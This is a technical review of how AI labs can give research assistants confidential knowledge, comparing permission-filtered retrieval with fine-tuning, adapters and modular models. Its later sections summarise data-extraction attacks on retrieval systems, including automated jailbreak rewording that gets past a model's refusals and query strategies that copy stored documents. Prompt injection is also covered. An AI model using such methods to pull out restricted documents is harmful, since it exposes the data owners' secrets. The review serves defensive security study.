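# Access-controlled retrieval versus fine-tuning for giving AI research assistants a lab's internal knowledge

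## Two ways to give a research assistant internal knowledge

AI labs use AI research assistants, which are programs that run on a language model, to answer staff questions, write code and plan experiments. The model has learned mostly from public text, so a lab that wants help with its unpublished methods has to supply them. It can keep them in documents outside the model and have software look up the relevant passages each time somebody asks a question. Engineers call this lookup retrieval, and they call the lookup and the answer together retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Alternatively, the lab can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the documents. This puts the knowledge into the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so it can answer without looking anything up.

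Suppose a lab has an unpublished recipe for training its models, including the data mix, the learning-rate schedule, and notes on which runs failed and why. Only ten researchers are allowed to know it. The lab wants its assistant to help those ten plan their next run, but to give the assistant's few hundred other users no help with the recipe.

Such a recipe is a research secret, unpublished knowledge that helps a lab build better AI. These secrets are hard to contain even without an assistant. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that a training recipe can exist at once as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A spy can copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer to talk, and an assistant with access to the recipe gives the spy another way to obtain it.

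Other organizations have the same problem. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told Fortune (2026) that perhaps one or two hundred people in the US intelligence community care deeply about it, and that millions of business people will face it with less at stake.

### Retrieval

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks of a few hundred words, so a forty-page recipe becomes perhaps sixty chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a point in a many-dimensional space. Texts about similar things get nearby points. A chunk on how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of a run will be near the question "why does our loss spike in the first thousand steps?", even though they share almost no words.

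The lab keeps the chunks and their embeddings in an index. The index and a record of who may read each item make up the document store. Each document's record is its access control list (ACL), and the recipe's ACL has ten names. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, the documentation of a commercial search service, permissions enter the index along with the text. The service can copy permissions automatically from some sources, including SharePoint, but the customer has to attach them for others. It supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that it may not enforce entries beyond its limits. The recipe's ten names are well within that limit, but a file shared individually with half the company might exceed it.

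When one of the ten asks a question *q*, the embedding model E turns it into a point as well. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) describes the next steps. The software scores each chunk by the dot product of its embedding with E(*q*), which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. It then joins the K highest-scoring chunks, *b*, to the question. The model M gives the answer M(*b* ∥ *q*), where ∥ means "followed by". The text given to M is called its context, and M itself does not change.

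That calculation ignores whether the user has permission to read a document. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026), of the software company Red Hat, add the missing condition that the system should return document *d* to user *u* only if relevance(*q*, *d*) exceeds a threshold and the policy P(*u*, *d*) is "permit". They gave three invented departments 100 documents each and sent 300 queries from people in one department for another's files. Without the condition, 98 to 100% of these queries returned forbidden text. With it, none did, and neither did any of 90 prompts that tried to manipulate the system, for instance by impersonating someone with more authority. This was a small synthetic test of their own software, but there is a clear reason why no forbidden text was returned. The filter does not use the language model, so a clever prompt cannot change what it permits.

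*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a larger count, in which search without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts. Search that checked permissions before ranking put none into 200,000 contexts.

### Filtering before or after the search

Post-filtering searches the whole index and then discards matches the user isn't allowed to read. Pre-filtering searches only the chunks the user is allowed to read. Either method keeps the recipe away from the model if the software applies it before filling the context, but the two differ in what they return to a permitted user.

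Suppose one of the ten asks about data mixes, and the index is full of chunks on data mixes from other compartments, bodies of secrets open only to named people who need them for their work. Post-filtering might fetch 25 matches, discard them all and return nothing, although the recipe has the answer. Arceo and Narsing measured this as recall at five, the share of the relevant chunks that appear in the first five results. It was 1.000 with 100 chunks in the index, 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000, even though the software fetched five times as many candidates as it needed. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found no loss from post-filtering, but its searches included only eight distractors and the filter had twenty places to fill. The two results are consistent, because post-filtering works until forbidden chunks crowd out the permitted ones, which a lab with many compartments should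 expect to happen.

The software can compensate by fetching more items. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) defines an inflation factor as the number of items in an index divided by the number a given user may read. The search has to widen by about that factor to keep its recall. If the index holds a million chunks and a researcher may read 50,000, the factor is 20.

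Pre-filtering avoids the empty result, but in Microsoft's own benchmarks it was almost always slower than post-filtering, and slower by orders of magnitude on larger datasets. Microsoft still made pre-filtering the default for indexes created since about October 2023, because the company prioritizes the quality of results over speed.

A lab can also build a separate index for each group of readers, so that every search covers only material the group is permitted to see. Han and colleagues note that the lab must then store another copy of a document for each group that shares it. A recipe that only ten people may read takes almost no extra storage. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists separate indexes and filters as common practice, along with gateways that make the access decision outside the database.

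### Assistants that search more than once

So far the assistant has searched once and then answered. The survey *SoK* (2026) calls this one-shot retrieval and contrasts it with iterative retrieval, where the model uses what it has found to choose its next search. A research assistant that works as an agent, choosing its own steps, retrieves iteratively. It might open the recipe, find a mention of a data-filtering note, search for the note, and then look for the failed run that prompted it.

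*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Microsoft. Over at most fifteen rounds, the model can search with up to five phrasings at a time, look for a term inside one document, open up to 1,800 lines of it, and summarize what it has read when space runs short. On a public benchmark of hard questions over long web pages, the system ranked a right document first 49.6% of the time, against 27.8% for the best embedding search. A single query to Microsoft's own search engine did so 8.4% of the time, but that engine trades quality for speed, so 27.8% is the fairer comparison. The repeated searching used 2.6 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as the single query. The developers ran these tests themselves, on public questions and with models that are no longer the strongest. But the gain is large, so judging retrieval by single lookups probably underestimates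 it.

Each additional search also requires another access decision. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, and that a long conversation carries text forward from turn to turn without another permission check. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents on tasks where access depended on facts they had to look up. With a checklist of what to verify, every model handled 97.2 to 100% of the access-restricted tasks correctly. Without it, agents tended to miss that a document was restricted before they read it. The models could apply the rule when prompted, but by the time an agent does so unprompted, the restricted text may already be in its context. The search software, not the model, therefore has to check permissions on every call, using the identity of the person asking.

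### Fine-tuning

The simplest way to train the recipe into a model is to continue its training, using the documents as new training text. The model predicts each next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable. Ovadia and colleagues call this continual pre-training. It usually needs a much lower learning rate than the original training, which means smaller adjustments to the weights. Otherwise the model can lose what it had learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

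Alternatively, the lab can write examples that each pair an input with the desired output. Some can be questions with answers from the recipe, and others can be tasks, such as a description of a planned run paired with the configuration an experienced researcher chose for it. Task examples are meant to teach know-how, the skill of using knowledge rather than reciting it. Ovadia and colleagues caution that training on general-purpose instructions and responses improves a model's overall quality without necessarily teaching it anything new. Examples written from the lab's own recipe do contain the recipe's facts, but the lab would need to test how well a model learns them.

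Neither method has to change all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. For a grid W, LoRA learns two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the model then computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin grids), B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The adapter can be stored in its own file, so a lab could train one on the recipe and attach it to the shared model only when one of the ten logs in.

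Whichever form the lab picks, each training step slightly adjusts a great many numbers, and the next document adjusts the same numbers again, so no part of the finished file holds only the recipe. In the document store, every chunk of the recipe is stored with the names of the ten people who may read it, and a search can check that list. The weights have no separate chunk to attach a list to, so anyone allowed to query the model can draw on anything it retained. An adapter reduces this problem because the lab can put an ACL on the whole file, but the contents of that file are still mixed together. Arceo and Narsing say their own filter protects the context, "not parametric memory", meaning what the weights hold. They add that a separate model for each group of users would fully isolate the groups, but judge this impractical at scale. Adapters weaken that objection, at least for a handful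 of compartments.

Some researchers are trying to enforce permissions inside the model. *Permit* (2026) intervenes in the model's internal representations while it generates text, so that the answer fits the user's role. This controls what the model outputs, but the restricted information remains in its weights.

### Four adversaries

A colleague without clearance who has an account can question the system or try an extraction attack, a series of queries meant to make it reveal stored documents or training data. Retrieval exposes the recipe to this colleague only if an access control list is wrong or a filter fails, whereas a fine-tuned model that the colleague may query exposes whatever it retained of the recipe.

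An outsider without an account can still get text in front of the assistant, for example in a web page or a code comment. If that text hides instructions and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user, the attack is called a prompt injection. Under retrieval, the instructions can reach whatever the current user may read, so the ACL gives no protection when that user is one of the ten. In a fine-tuned model, they can reach whatever the weights retained, regardless of who the user is. The outsider still needs a way to get the answer out, such as a web request that the assistant can make. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 42 of the 64 papers on attacks study ones that start from planted content, mostly to corrupt answers, and only 4 of the 56 papers on defences deal with that stage.

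Someone who steals the weights can copy the model file and run it elsewhere. If the lab relies on retrieval, the stolen model never trained on the recipe documents, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A thief who steals a fine-tuned model also gets what it retained of the documents, with unlimited time to question it. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, one of the RAND report's authors, explains that monitoring no longer matters after the theft and that a thief can fine-tune away any trained-in guardrails. An adapter file may be the most convenient thing to steal because it is small and full of the material that matters. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, already counts adapters distilled from retrieved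 documents among the targets for reconstruction.

The last kind of attacker steals the document store itself and gets the exact text of every compartment, because an ACL works only when software checks it. Encrypting the text but not the embeddings does not solve this, since an attacker can train a decoder that turns embeddings back into text. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which encrypting the embeddings as well cut the reconstruction's BLEU score, which measures word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100, from 83 to 12. A lab that fine-tunes can do without a searchable store, but it needs training files, which a thief can steal unless the lab deletes them after training.

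### What the evidence can show

Part of the case for either design is formal argument. If the filter checks every chunk and the ACLs are right, forbidden text cannot enter the context, and no experiment is needed to show this. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that the login system identifies users correctly and that every document carries the right label, and it does not cover insiders who run the servers. How often labels are wrong in a working lab has to be measured.

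Extraction experiments are good at proving that a leak exists but much worse at proving that none does, because a low score may only mean that the attack was weak. Liu and colleagues describe a test on clinical notes in which the attack recovered almost nothing even from the unprotected system, so the defence had almost nothing to stop. Of their 118 studies, 108 reported that the protection helped. But 51 allowed the attacker a single query, only 11 let the attacker adapt over several queries, and 16 considered an authorized user, which is what most of a lab's staff are. Readers also can't directly compare the headline success rates because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the attackers' access, budgets and targets differ between studies.

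Capability experiments compare what a model can do with retrieved text and with trained weights. They mostly use public questions with checkable answers, which test facts better than know-how. Removal tests try to extract a secret from a system after the secret's owner has withdrawn it. A model can pass many of these tests just by refusing to answer, and Liu and colleagues say that refusal measures compliance, not erasure. Studies of training on transcripts of an assistant's sessions bear on whether retrieved text ends up in the weights. They can show that this happens, but how much of it happens in a particular lab depends on training data that outsiders never see.

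Deployed systems are evidence of what companies were willing to ship. Companies sometimes disclose limits in their documentation, as Microsoft does, but the documentation describes how a product should behave, and companies have little reason to publicize leaks that nobody else noticed.

Experts can assess things that few people can test, such as how easily a researcher lets something slip in conversation. For the RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews, and had them rate lines of attack as feasible or not. The group was small and met well before the assistants that labs now use existed.

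## What access rules can guarantee for documents and for trained models

A lab that fine-tunes can only decide who may use the whole model. *Position*, a Microsoft paper (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), gives a rule for doing this safely: a company may give a user a fine-tuned model only if the user may read every document the model was fine-tuned on.

Bhatt and colleagues' argument for the rule assumes that the company starts from a public model, which contains none of its secrets. Anything confidential in the fine-tuned model must then come from the fine-tuning documents, so a user who may read all of those can't extract anything forbidden, no matter how much the model memorized or how skilled the attacker is. An AI lab, however, usually starts from its own model. If that model has already trained on internal code or documents, the user must be allowed to read those too.

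For the recipe, the rule means that only the ten named researchers can use a model fine-tuned on it. If the lab adds a second secret to the training data that only six of the ten may read, the other four lose access to the model. The rule can also be stricter than necessary, because it bars anyone who may not read a training document from using the model, even if the model retained nothing from that document. Bhatt and colleagues accept this limitation because they found no other defence that guarantees nothing will leak.

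### Safe models as bicliques

Bhatt and colleagues restate the rule as a question about graphs. Each document and each user is a node, and a line connects a document to a user if the document's ACL includes that user. The graph is bipartite, meaning that lines only connect documents to users. A biclique is a group of documents and a group of users in which every document is connected to every user, so all of those users may read all of those documents.

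Their theorem is that a company can get a safe model from any biclique by training on its documents and giving the model to its users. Conversely, the documents and users of any safe model must form a biclique, because otherwise at least one user would have a model trained on a document they may not read.

Suppose researchers A, B, C and D share six documents. Everyone may read documents 1 and 2. Only A and B may read 3 and 4, only B and C may read 5, and only D may read 6. The graph has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 lines, one for each permitted pair of researcher and document. A query-time filter serves all 15 because it checks each pair separately. A fine-tuned model can serve only the pairs inside one biclique. The table lists every biclique to which the lab cannot add another researcher or document.

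| Who gets the model | Documents it trains on | Pairs served |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1, 2 | 8 |
| A, B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| B, C | 1, 2, 5 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| D | 1, 2, 6 | 3 |

The best single model therefore serves 8 of the 15 pairs, and the lab can reach that number in two ways. A model for everyone covers only the two least secret of the six documents, while a model for A and B covers four documents but serves only half the users. Adding a document can never enlarge the group allowed to use the model, and adding a user can never enlarge the set of documents it may cover. Counting pairs also treats all documents as equally valuable, which suits research secrets poorly because document 6 might matter more than the other five together. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weighting important users or documents more heavily as a future extension.

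The lab can cover all 15 pairs by training three models: one for A and B, one for B and C, and one for D. But B then has to query two models, and neither can connect document 3 with document 5. To give B everything in one place, the lab has to train a fourth model. With *n* compartments, there are 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 possible combinations, which is 7 for three compartments and 1,023 for ten. A lab needs a model only for the combinations its staff hold, so a few hundred users need at most a few hundred models. That is still a lot of training, whereas adding a compartment to a document store only requires a new list of names.

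Finding the best biclique is also hard in a large organization. Each group of users determines which documents a model can train on, and there are too many groups to try them all. Four researchers form 15 groups, but 300 form about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Deciding whether a graph has a biclique with at least *k* lines is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast solution. Some programs find exact answers by discarding groups early when they cannot lead to the best biclique, but Bhatt and colleagues warn that these programs need a lot of computation on dense graphs, which companies often have.

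If an administrator already knows who the model is for, one pass through the documents is enough to pick out those whose ACLs include all the intended users. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues use a heuristic, a shortcut that usually finds a good answer. It takes each distinct ACL as a candidate group, collects every document that the whole group may read, and adds any other user who may read all of those documents. It then drops candidates with too few users or documents and keeps the one with the most pairs. The example has four distinct ACLs, which give 8, 8, 6 and 3 pairs, so the heuristic finds a best model without trying all 15 groups.

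The heuristic always finds the maximum if the best group of users is exactly the ACL of some document. This is likely where a few standing teams control most of the files, but less likely where people share files one at a time. Suppose A and B write three notes and share each with a different third colleague. The best model trains on all three notes and is available to A and B, which makes 6 user-note pairs. But no ACL consists of just A and B, so the heuristic picks a model trained on one note, with 3 pairs. That model is still safe, but less useful than the best one. Microsoft offers customers a fine-tuning service based on this heuristic.

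### Deterministic and probabilistic checks

The query-time filter and the rule for models are both deterministic checks, since the software only looks for a name on a list. (Bhatt and colleagues extend the check to everyone taking part in a conversation.) A probabilistic check evaluates content, for instance by using a classifier to label answers that look confidential, and is sometimes wrong. An output filter can detect a patient number, but it can't determine whether an ordinary sentence about learning rates came from a document that this user may not read.

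Differential privacy comes closer to a guarantee than any other probabilistic method. It adds noise during training so that including one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance for failure. Bhatt and colleagues object that a company's secrets are spread over many related records. For *k* records, the factor grows to e<sup>kε</sup>. If the recipe's sixty chunks count as sixty records and ε is 1, the bound is e<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>26</sup>, which is too large to provide any protection. The lab could add much more noise, but Bhatt and colleagues judge that the model would then be too poor to use.

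In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) measured how well a language model filters by permission. Real company files were not available, so they used 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons and assigned each user a character class as a role. A wizard, for example, may ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. Of the 389 queries, 261 were for information outside the user's role. The model read a description of the role and decided whether to accept the question and, later, whether to release the answer. The best of four models was right 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a conventional filter that matched the role against tags on each spell.

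Going by the precision and recall that Lorenzo and colleagues report, roughly 23 of the 261 forbidden queries got through with the language model as filter, against about 5 with the tags. Both systems also wrongly refused more than 30 of the 128 permitted queries, in the case of the tags partly because the search had missed the right spell. The leaks with the tags happened because the answering model had learned about the spells in its original training and answered from memory, not because the filter failed. Fine-tuning creates the same problem because it deliberately trains the lab's internal knowledge into the model.

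These were small models, and current ones would do better. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 still struggled when several access rules interacted. Newer models did well on *DEPUTYBENCH* once they had a checklist. But an attacker can keep trying. If a check stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Lorenzo and colleagues propose using the language model to supplement ordinary access control, which seems the right role for it.

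### Dividing the weights by permission

The rule for fine-tuned models is so restrictive because it applies to the weights as a whole. If a lab kept each compartment's knowledge in a separate part of the weights, it could switch parts on and off for each user and apply the rule to each part. Several groups have built systems like this, but their guarantees differ in kind. Some guarantees are architectural, meaning that a document can't leak if it influenced none of the numbers that enter the calculation. Others are learned and hold only as long as the trained model behaves as intended.

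The simplest design has one LoRA adapter per compartment. *AdapterSwap* (2024) tried this on web text, treating each domain in the collection as a compartment, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model chooses among. Llama 2 had a perplexity of 2.4 with the right adapter and 15.2 when only the other adapters were available, so withholding an adapter removed most of what the model needed to predict that domain's text.

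*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proves for this design that if the login system identifies the user correctly and the software loads only the adapters for that user's compartments, every answer depends only on the base model and permitted data. The guarantee comes from the architecture, because the software picks adapters from a table that no prompt can change.

Giving each compartment its own adapter works less well when a user belongs to several compartments. Jayaraman and colleagues trained adapters on short factual questions from ten subject areas and measured how much more accurate the right adapter was than a wrong one. With one subject per user, the gap was as large as 50 percentage points. For users with two subjects on Llama 3.1 8B, running both adapters together gave a gap of 20 points, merging them into one gave 18, and training a new adapter on both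 subjects' data gave 59. With more than two subjects, running the adapters together made performance collapse. The method that worked best therefore needs an adapter for every combination of compartments, which again means as many as 2<sup>n</sup> adapters. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the differences are large.

A more sophisticated merging method might avoid this. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested one that accounts for the directions in which adapters change the weights, and found no gain over plain averaging. But their merged models answered only about 0.5 to 1.2% of the questions correctly, which is too few to establish whether such methods help.

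Jayaraman and colleagues also tested the separation between compartments with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data. On four of their five datasets, attacks on single adapters scored between 0.93 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1.00 is perfect. They interpret these scores as evidence that the compartments are well separated. The scores also mean that each adapter carries clear traces of its training text, so loading the wrong one for a user would be a serious leak.

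The way adapters are chosen can also weaken the guarantee. *AC-LoRA* picks them by the user's permissions and by how similar the question is to the documents behind each adapter, so it has to keep embeddings of those documents. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) instead stores a compact summary of each adapter, but warns that even the summary may preserve information about the underlying data. The lab would have to protect these embeddings or summaries as well.

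Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, use a small trained network in place of a table. If the prompt starts with a secret token, the network picks an adapter that reveals private data. Otherwise, it picks one that masks the data. The network chose correctly in all of their tests, but a table would not have needed testing. A stolen token works until the company revokes it, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy did not set out to prevent misuse by authorized insiders. Passwords are even weaker when the model has learned to respond to them. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) points out that an attacker who can fine-tune such a model can bring out the locked behaviour without the password.

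*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into larger parts than adapters do, using a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks which of them process each token. Each owner of private data freezes a copy of the same public model and trains one new expert and its router entry. The owners can then combine their experts without pooling their data. Leaving out an expert and its router entry removes every weight that its owner's data changed, so this guarantee is also architectural.

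One optional step slightly weakens this guarantee. After combining the experts, Shi and colleagues tune the router on public texts that resemble each private collection. Because the private data guided the choice of those texts, the router could retain a faint trace of it after the expert is removed. Skipping the step lowered the average score on 31 tasks only from 52.4 to 51.3.

The public model alone averaged 42.4, so the private experts added about ten points. (Shi and colleagues describe this as a 41% relative gain, although their two averages give 24%.) In a smaller trial with four experts, the combined model scored 47.8. A model trained jointly on all the collections scored 46.3 with the same computing budget and 51.5 with twice as much. Without the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

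While an expert is switched on, however, its data can leak, as with any fine-tuned model. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and allowed ten attempts at each. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word. A model trained only on the mathematics reproduced 1.6%, and the public model, which was not trained on it, reproduced 0.1%. The test counts only near-copies, so it would miss a secret leaked in a paraphrase. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners of sensitive data.

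*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) builds the divisions into the model from the start. The model has a shared core and a small module for each restricted subject, and text on a subject always trains its module. But in the main experiment, about half of the restricted batches also trained the core, which every user's answers depend on. The isolation is therefore learned, and only measurement can show how good it is.

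The separation is good by the researchers' measurements, which compare each model with an ordinary one and record how far through training the ordinary model was when it performed equally well. On children's stories sorted by topic, the modular model matched 95% of a full training run on topics that were switched on. On one switched-off topic, it matched 61%. A model never trained on that topic still matched 65%, because predicting a story depends largely on general English, so by this measure the switched-off topic left nothing useful behind. The modules also worked together without loss, whereas LoRA adapters generally got worse when combined. Roland and colleagues found similar separation in models of up to 5 billion parameters, still far smaller than a leading lab's model. Since the modules form during the original training, the method suits broad, stable subjects better than a recipe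 written last week.

*DOMBA* (2025) protects secrets by combining two models trained on documents with different access levels. It averages their predictions with a formula that stays close to the smaller value, such as the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). If a model trained on the recipe gives a learning rate a probability of 0.9, and the other model gives it 0.001, the result is about 0.002. The combined model keeps knowledge that both models have. The averaging limits the probability of a leak but doesn't rule one out, and it also prevents the combined model from helping the ten permitted researchers with the recipe.

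*Permit* adjusts a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to match the user's permissions. To find out what to adjust, its developers compared the activations with and without a description of those permissions in the prompt. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. Permit applies a small trained correction along such directions, with separate settings for each permission level.

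Permit's developers tested it on questions about medical records in which each role may see only certain fields. Without any control, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed restricted information in 97% of cases. Stating the rules in the prompt cut this to 9.0%, and Permit cut it to 0.0%. Qwen2.5 7B disclosed restricted information in 97% of cases without control, 42.2% with the rules in the prompt and 2.5% with Permit. The answers stayed useful, with Llama's F1 score (which combines correctness and completeness) at 82.8% with Permit, compared with 85.3% without control. When users pretended to be administrators, Llama with Permit disclosed restricted information in 1.0% of cases.

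These results are strong for a learned control, though the developers claim no formal guarantee. The test put the restricted fields in the context, so it provides little evidence about secrets in the weights. Permit looks most useful when a user may read only part of a document, because an ACL on the whole file can't grant partial access.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing the weights is unlikely to work, because it is nearly impossible to separate one privilege level's knowledge from a model's general abilities without damaging the model. *FlexOlmo* is good evidence against this for subjects as different as news and mathematics. But an AI lab's compartments all concern how to build AI, so they overlap much more. When Jayaraman and colleagues split a set of medical questions into ten similar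 groups, the wrong adapter did about as well as the right one. An architectural guarantee still holds in that case, but it covers only a compartment's documents, not knowledge that a neighbouring compartment also contains.

### What access lists leave out

An ACL covers one document at a time, so it can't stop somebody from working out a secret from several documents they are allowed to read. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × T arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. Suppose T is part of the recipe and only the ten researchers are allowed to know it. One document open to all staff gives the computation booked for the run, 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and another gives the model's size, 10<sup>11</sup> parameters. Any staff member can divide the first number by six times the second and get T, ten trillion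 tokens.

A query-time filter would correctly let both documents through, and Bhatt and colleagues' rule would allow all staff to use a model fine-tuned on both. In a sense neither system leaks anything, because a careful reader could do the same sum. But few people would think to look for both documents, and an assistant that searches repeatedly can bring them together in one answer. *Permit* includes combining and inferring among the ways a model can reveal unauthorized information, but doesn't report a separate test of this.

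In principle, the lab could list the forbidden combinations. The six documents in the example make only 15 pairs, but a store with a million chunks makes about 500 billion, and revealing a secret may take three or more pieces. Restricting one of the pieces, such as the model's size, is more practical, although it hides that piece from people who need it for ordinary work.

The other gap is that an ACL can be wrong. Suppose someone shares document 5 with all four researchers by mistake. Under retrieval, A and D can fetch it until somebody corrects the list, and the next search leaves it out. Under fine-tuning, the mistake makes document 5 more likely to be chosen for training. A model for all four researchers can now train on documents 1, 2 and 5, which makes 12 pairs instead of 8, so the heuristic picks that combination. Correcting the list after training does not change the weights. The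 same problem arises when a correct ACL changes later.

A single permission error also does more damage in a trained model than in a document store. If one ACL in a thousand is too broad, the store exposes one document in a thousand. At the same error rate, and if the errors are independent, a training set of 1,000 documents has a 63% chance of including at least one that some of the model's users should not see.

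Labels can also be missing. Roland and colleagues tested this with half of their training data unlabelled. Filtering and LoRA adapters treated the unlabelled text as open to everyone, so restricted knowledge went into the shared weights. With the restricted subjects switched off, these models still matched 85% of a full training run on those subjects. The modular model matched 60%, probably because unlabelled text on a subject mostly changed the module that already specialized in it.

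## Experiments that extract documents from retrieval systems

A query-time filter controls which documents reach the model. Extraction experiments test what a user can make the model do with documents already in its context, usually repeat them word for word. The systems in these experiments have no per-user permissions, so any user can search the whole store. The results show how much an attacker could copy if a lab relied on the model alone to keep the recipe secret.

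### How an attack works

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, divide an attack into three parts. The extraction instruction tells the model to repeat the text in its context. The jailbreak operator rewords that instruction so that the model doesn't refuse. The retrieval trigger is text on some subject, which makes the search fetch documents on that subject. The attacker can word the instruction in advance and then change only the trigger, so that each query retrieves documents the attacker has not yet seen.

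Suppose the recipe's sixty chunks are in an unprotected store and the assistant retrieves ten chunks per question. Six queries would copy the whole recipe if each used a trigger on a different topic, such as learning rates or data filtering, and fetched ten new chunks. Real attacks need more queries because different triggers often fetch the same chunks.

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks against the same systems and separately measured the share of queries the model complied with and the share of fetched chunks that were new. The amount leaked was roughly the product of the two. In one attack on GPT-5.1, with a store of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, the model complied with 99.0% of queries and 85.7% of the chunks were new. The product is 84.8%, and the measured leak was 83.2%. Another attack fetched new chunks just as efficiently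 from the same emails, but Qwen-3-235B complied with only 0.5% of its queries, so almost nothing leaked. A defence can therefore work by bringing either share close to zero.

### How much the attacks recovered

Early attacks hardly needed a jailbreak. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) picked 25 customized versions of ChatGPT at random and got every one to leak stored text within two queries. They then built their own stores and sent 100 queries to each, copying 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection (about 47,000 words). The recipe is perhaps 18,000 words long, so an attack that copies a tiny share of a big store could still take the whole recipe.

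Later models refused more often. He and colleagues built a store of 1,000 conversations between patients and doctors, retrieved ten per query and allowed each attack about 300 queries. In the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, they added a warning not to disclose the stored text. Under these conditions, five other attacks recovered nothing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their own attack, SECRET, recovered 34.0% of the store from Claude and 46 to 49% from systems built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Without the warning, the gap on Claude was smaller, with one of the older attacks recovering 11.1% and SECRET 36.5%.

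SECRET gets past refusals by automated trial and error. One language model proposes rewordings of the instruction, another scores the target's replies, and the best rewordings guide the next round. The process averaged fewer than 16 queries to the target. When He and colleagues tested the parts one at a time on GPT-4o mini, the model refused every query that used the plain instruction. Rewording the instruction raised the share recovered from 0 to 32.5%, and better triggers raised it to 54.2%.

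SECRET finds those triggers by first using random encyclopedia text to reach some part of the store, then using variations on whatever it found there. ALDEN, an attack by Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), uses the answers so far to estimate which subjects the store covers, then directs its queries towards the neglected ones. Lyu and colleagues report that ALDEN extracted 688 different chunks from a medical store with GPT-4, against 475 for the best earlier attack. The maximum was 750, from 250 queries at three chunks each. The 688 figure needs some caution because they also report 1,714 leaked chunks in total, including repeats, which is more than the queries could have returned if each returned chunk was counted once. The medical dataset has 200,000 dialogues, so if they indexed all of it, 688 chunks would be well under 1% of the store.

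An attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method to choose queries that extract new material. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks on four stores by the share of retrieved items that were new. DGEA, an attack that steers away from text it has already extracted, scored 60.9%. A baseline that aims at random points in the embedding space scored 56.9%, and 71.8% once the researchers made each query differ from the earlier ones. DGEA worked well only if the attacker used the same embedding model as the store. An outsider might not know which model that is, but the lab's own staff could probably find out.

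*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no language model on the attacker's side. It swaps individual tokens in text it has already extracted and sends the result as the next trigger. The attack recovered up to 96.9% of a store within a fixed number of queries, and it needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than earlier attacks to recover half. ALDEN does use a language model to write its queries, but 250 of them cost only about two cents.

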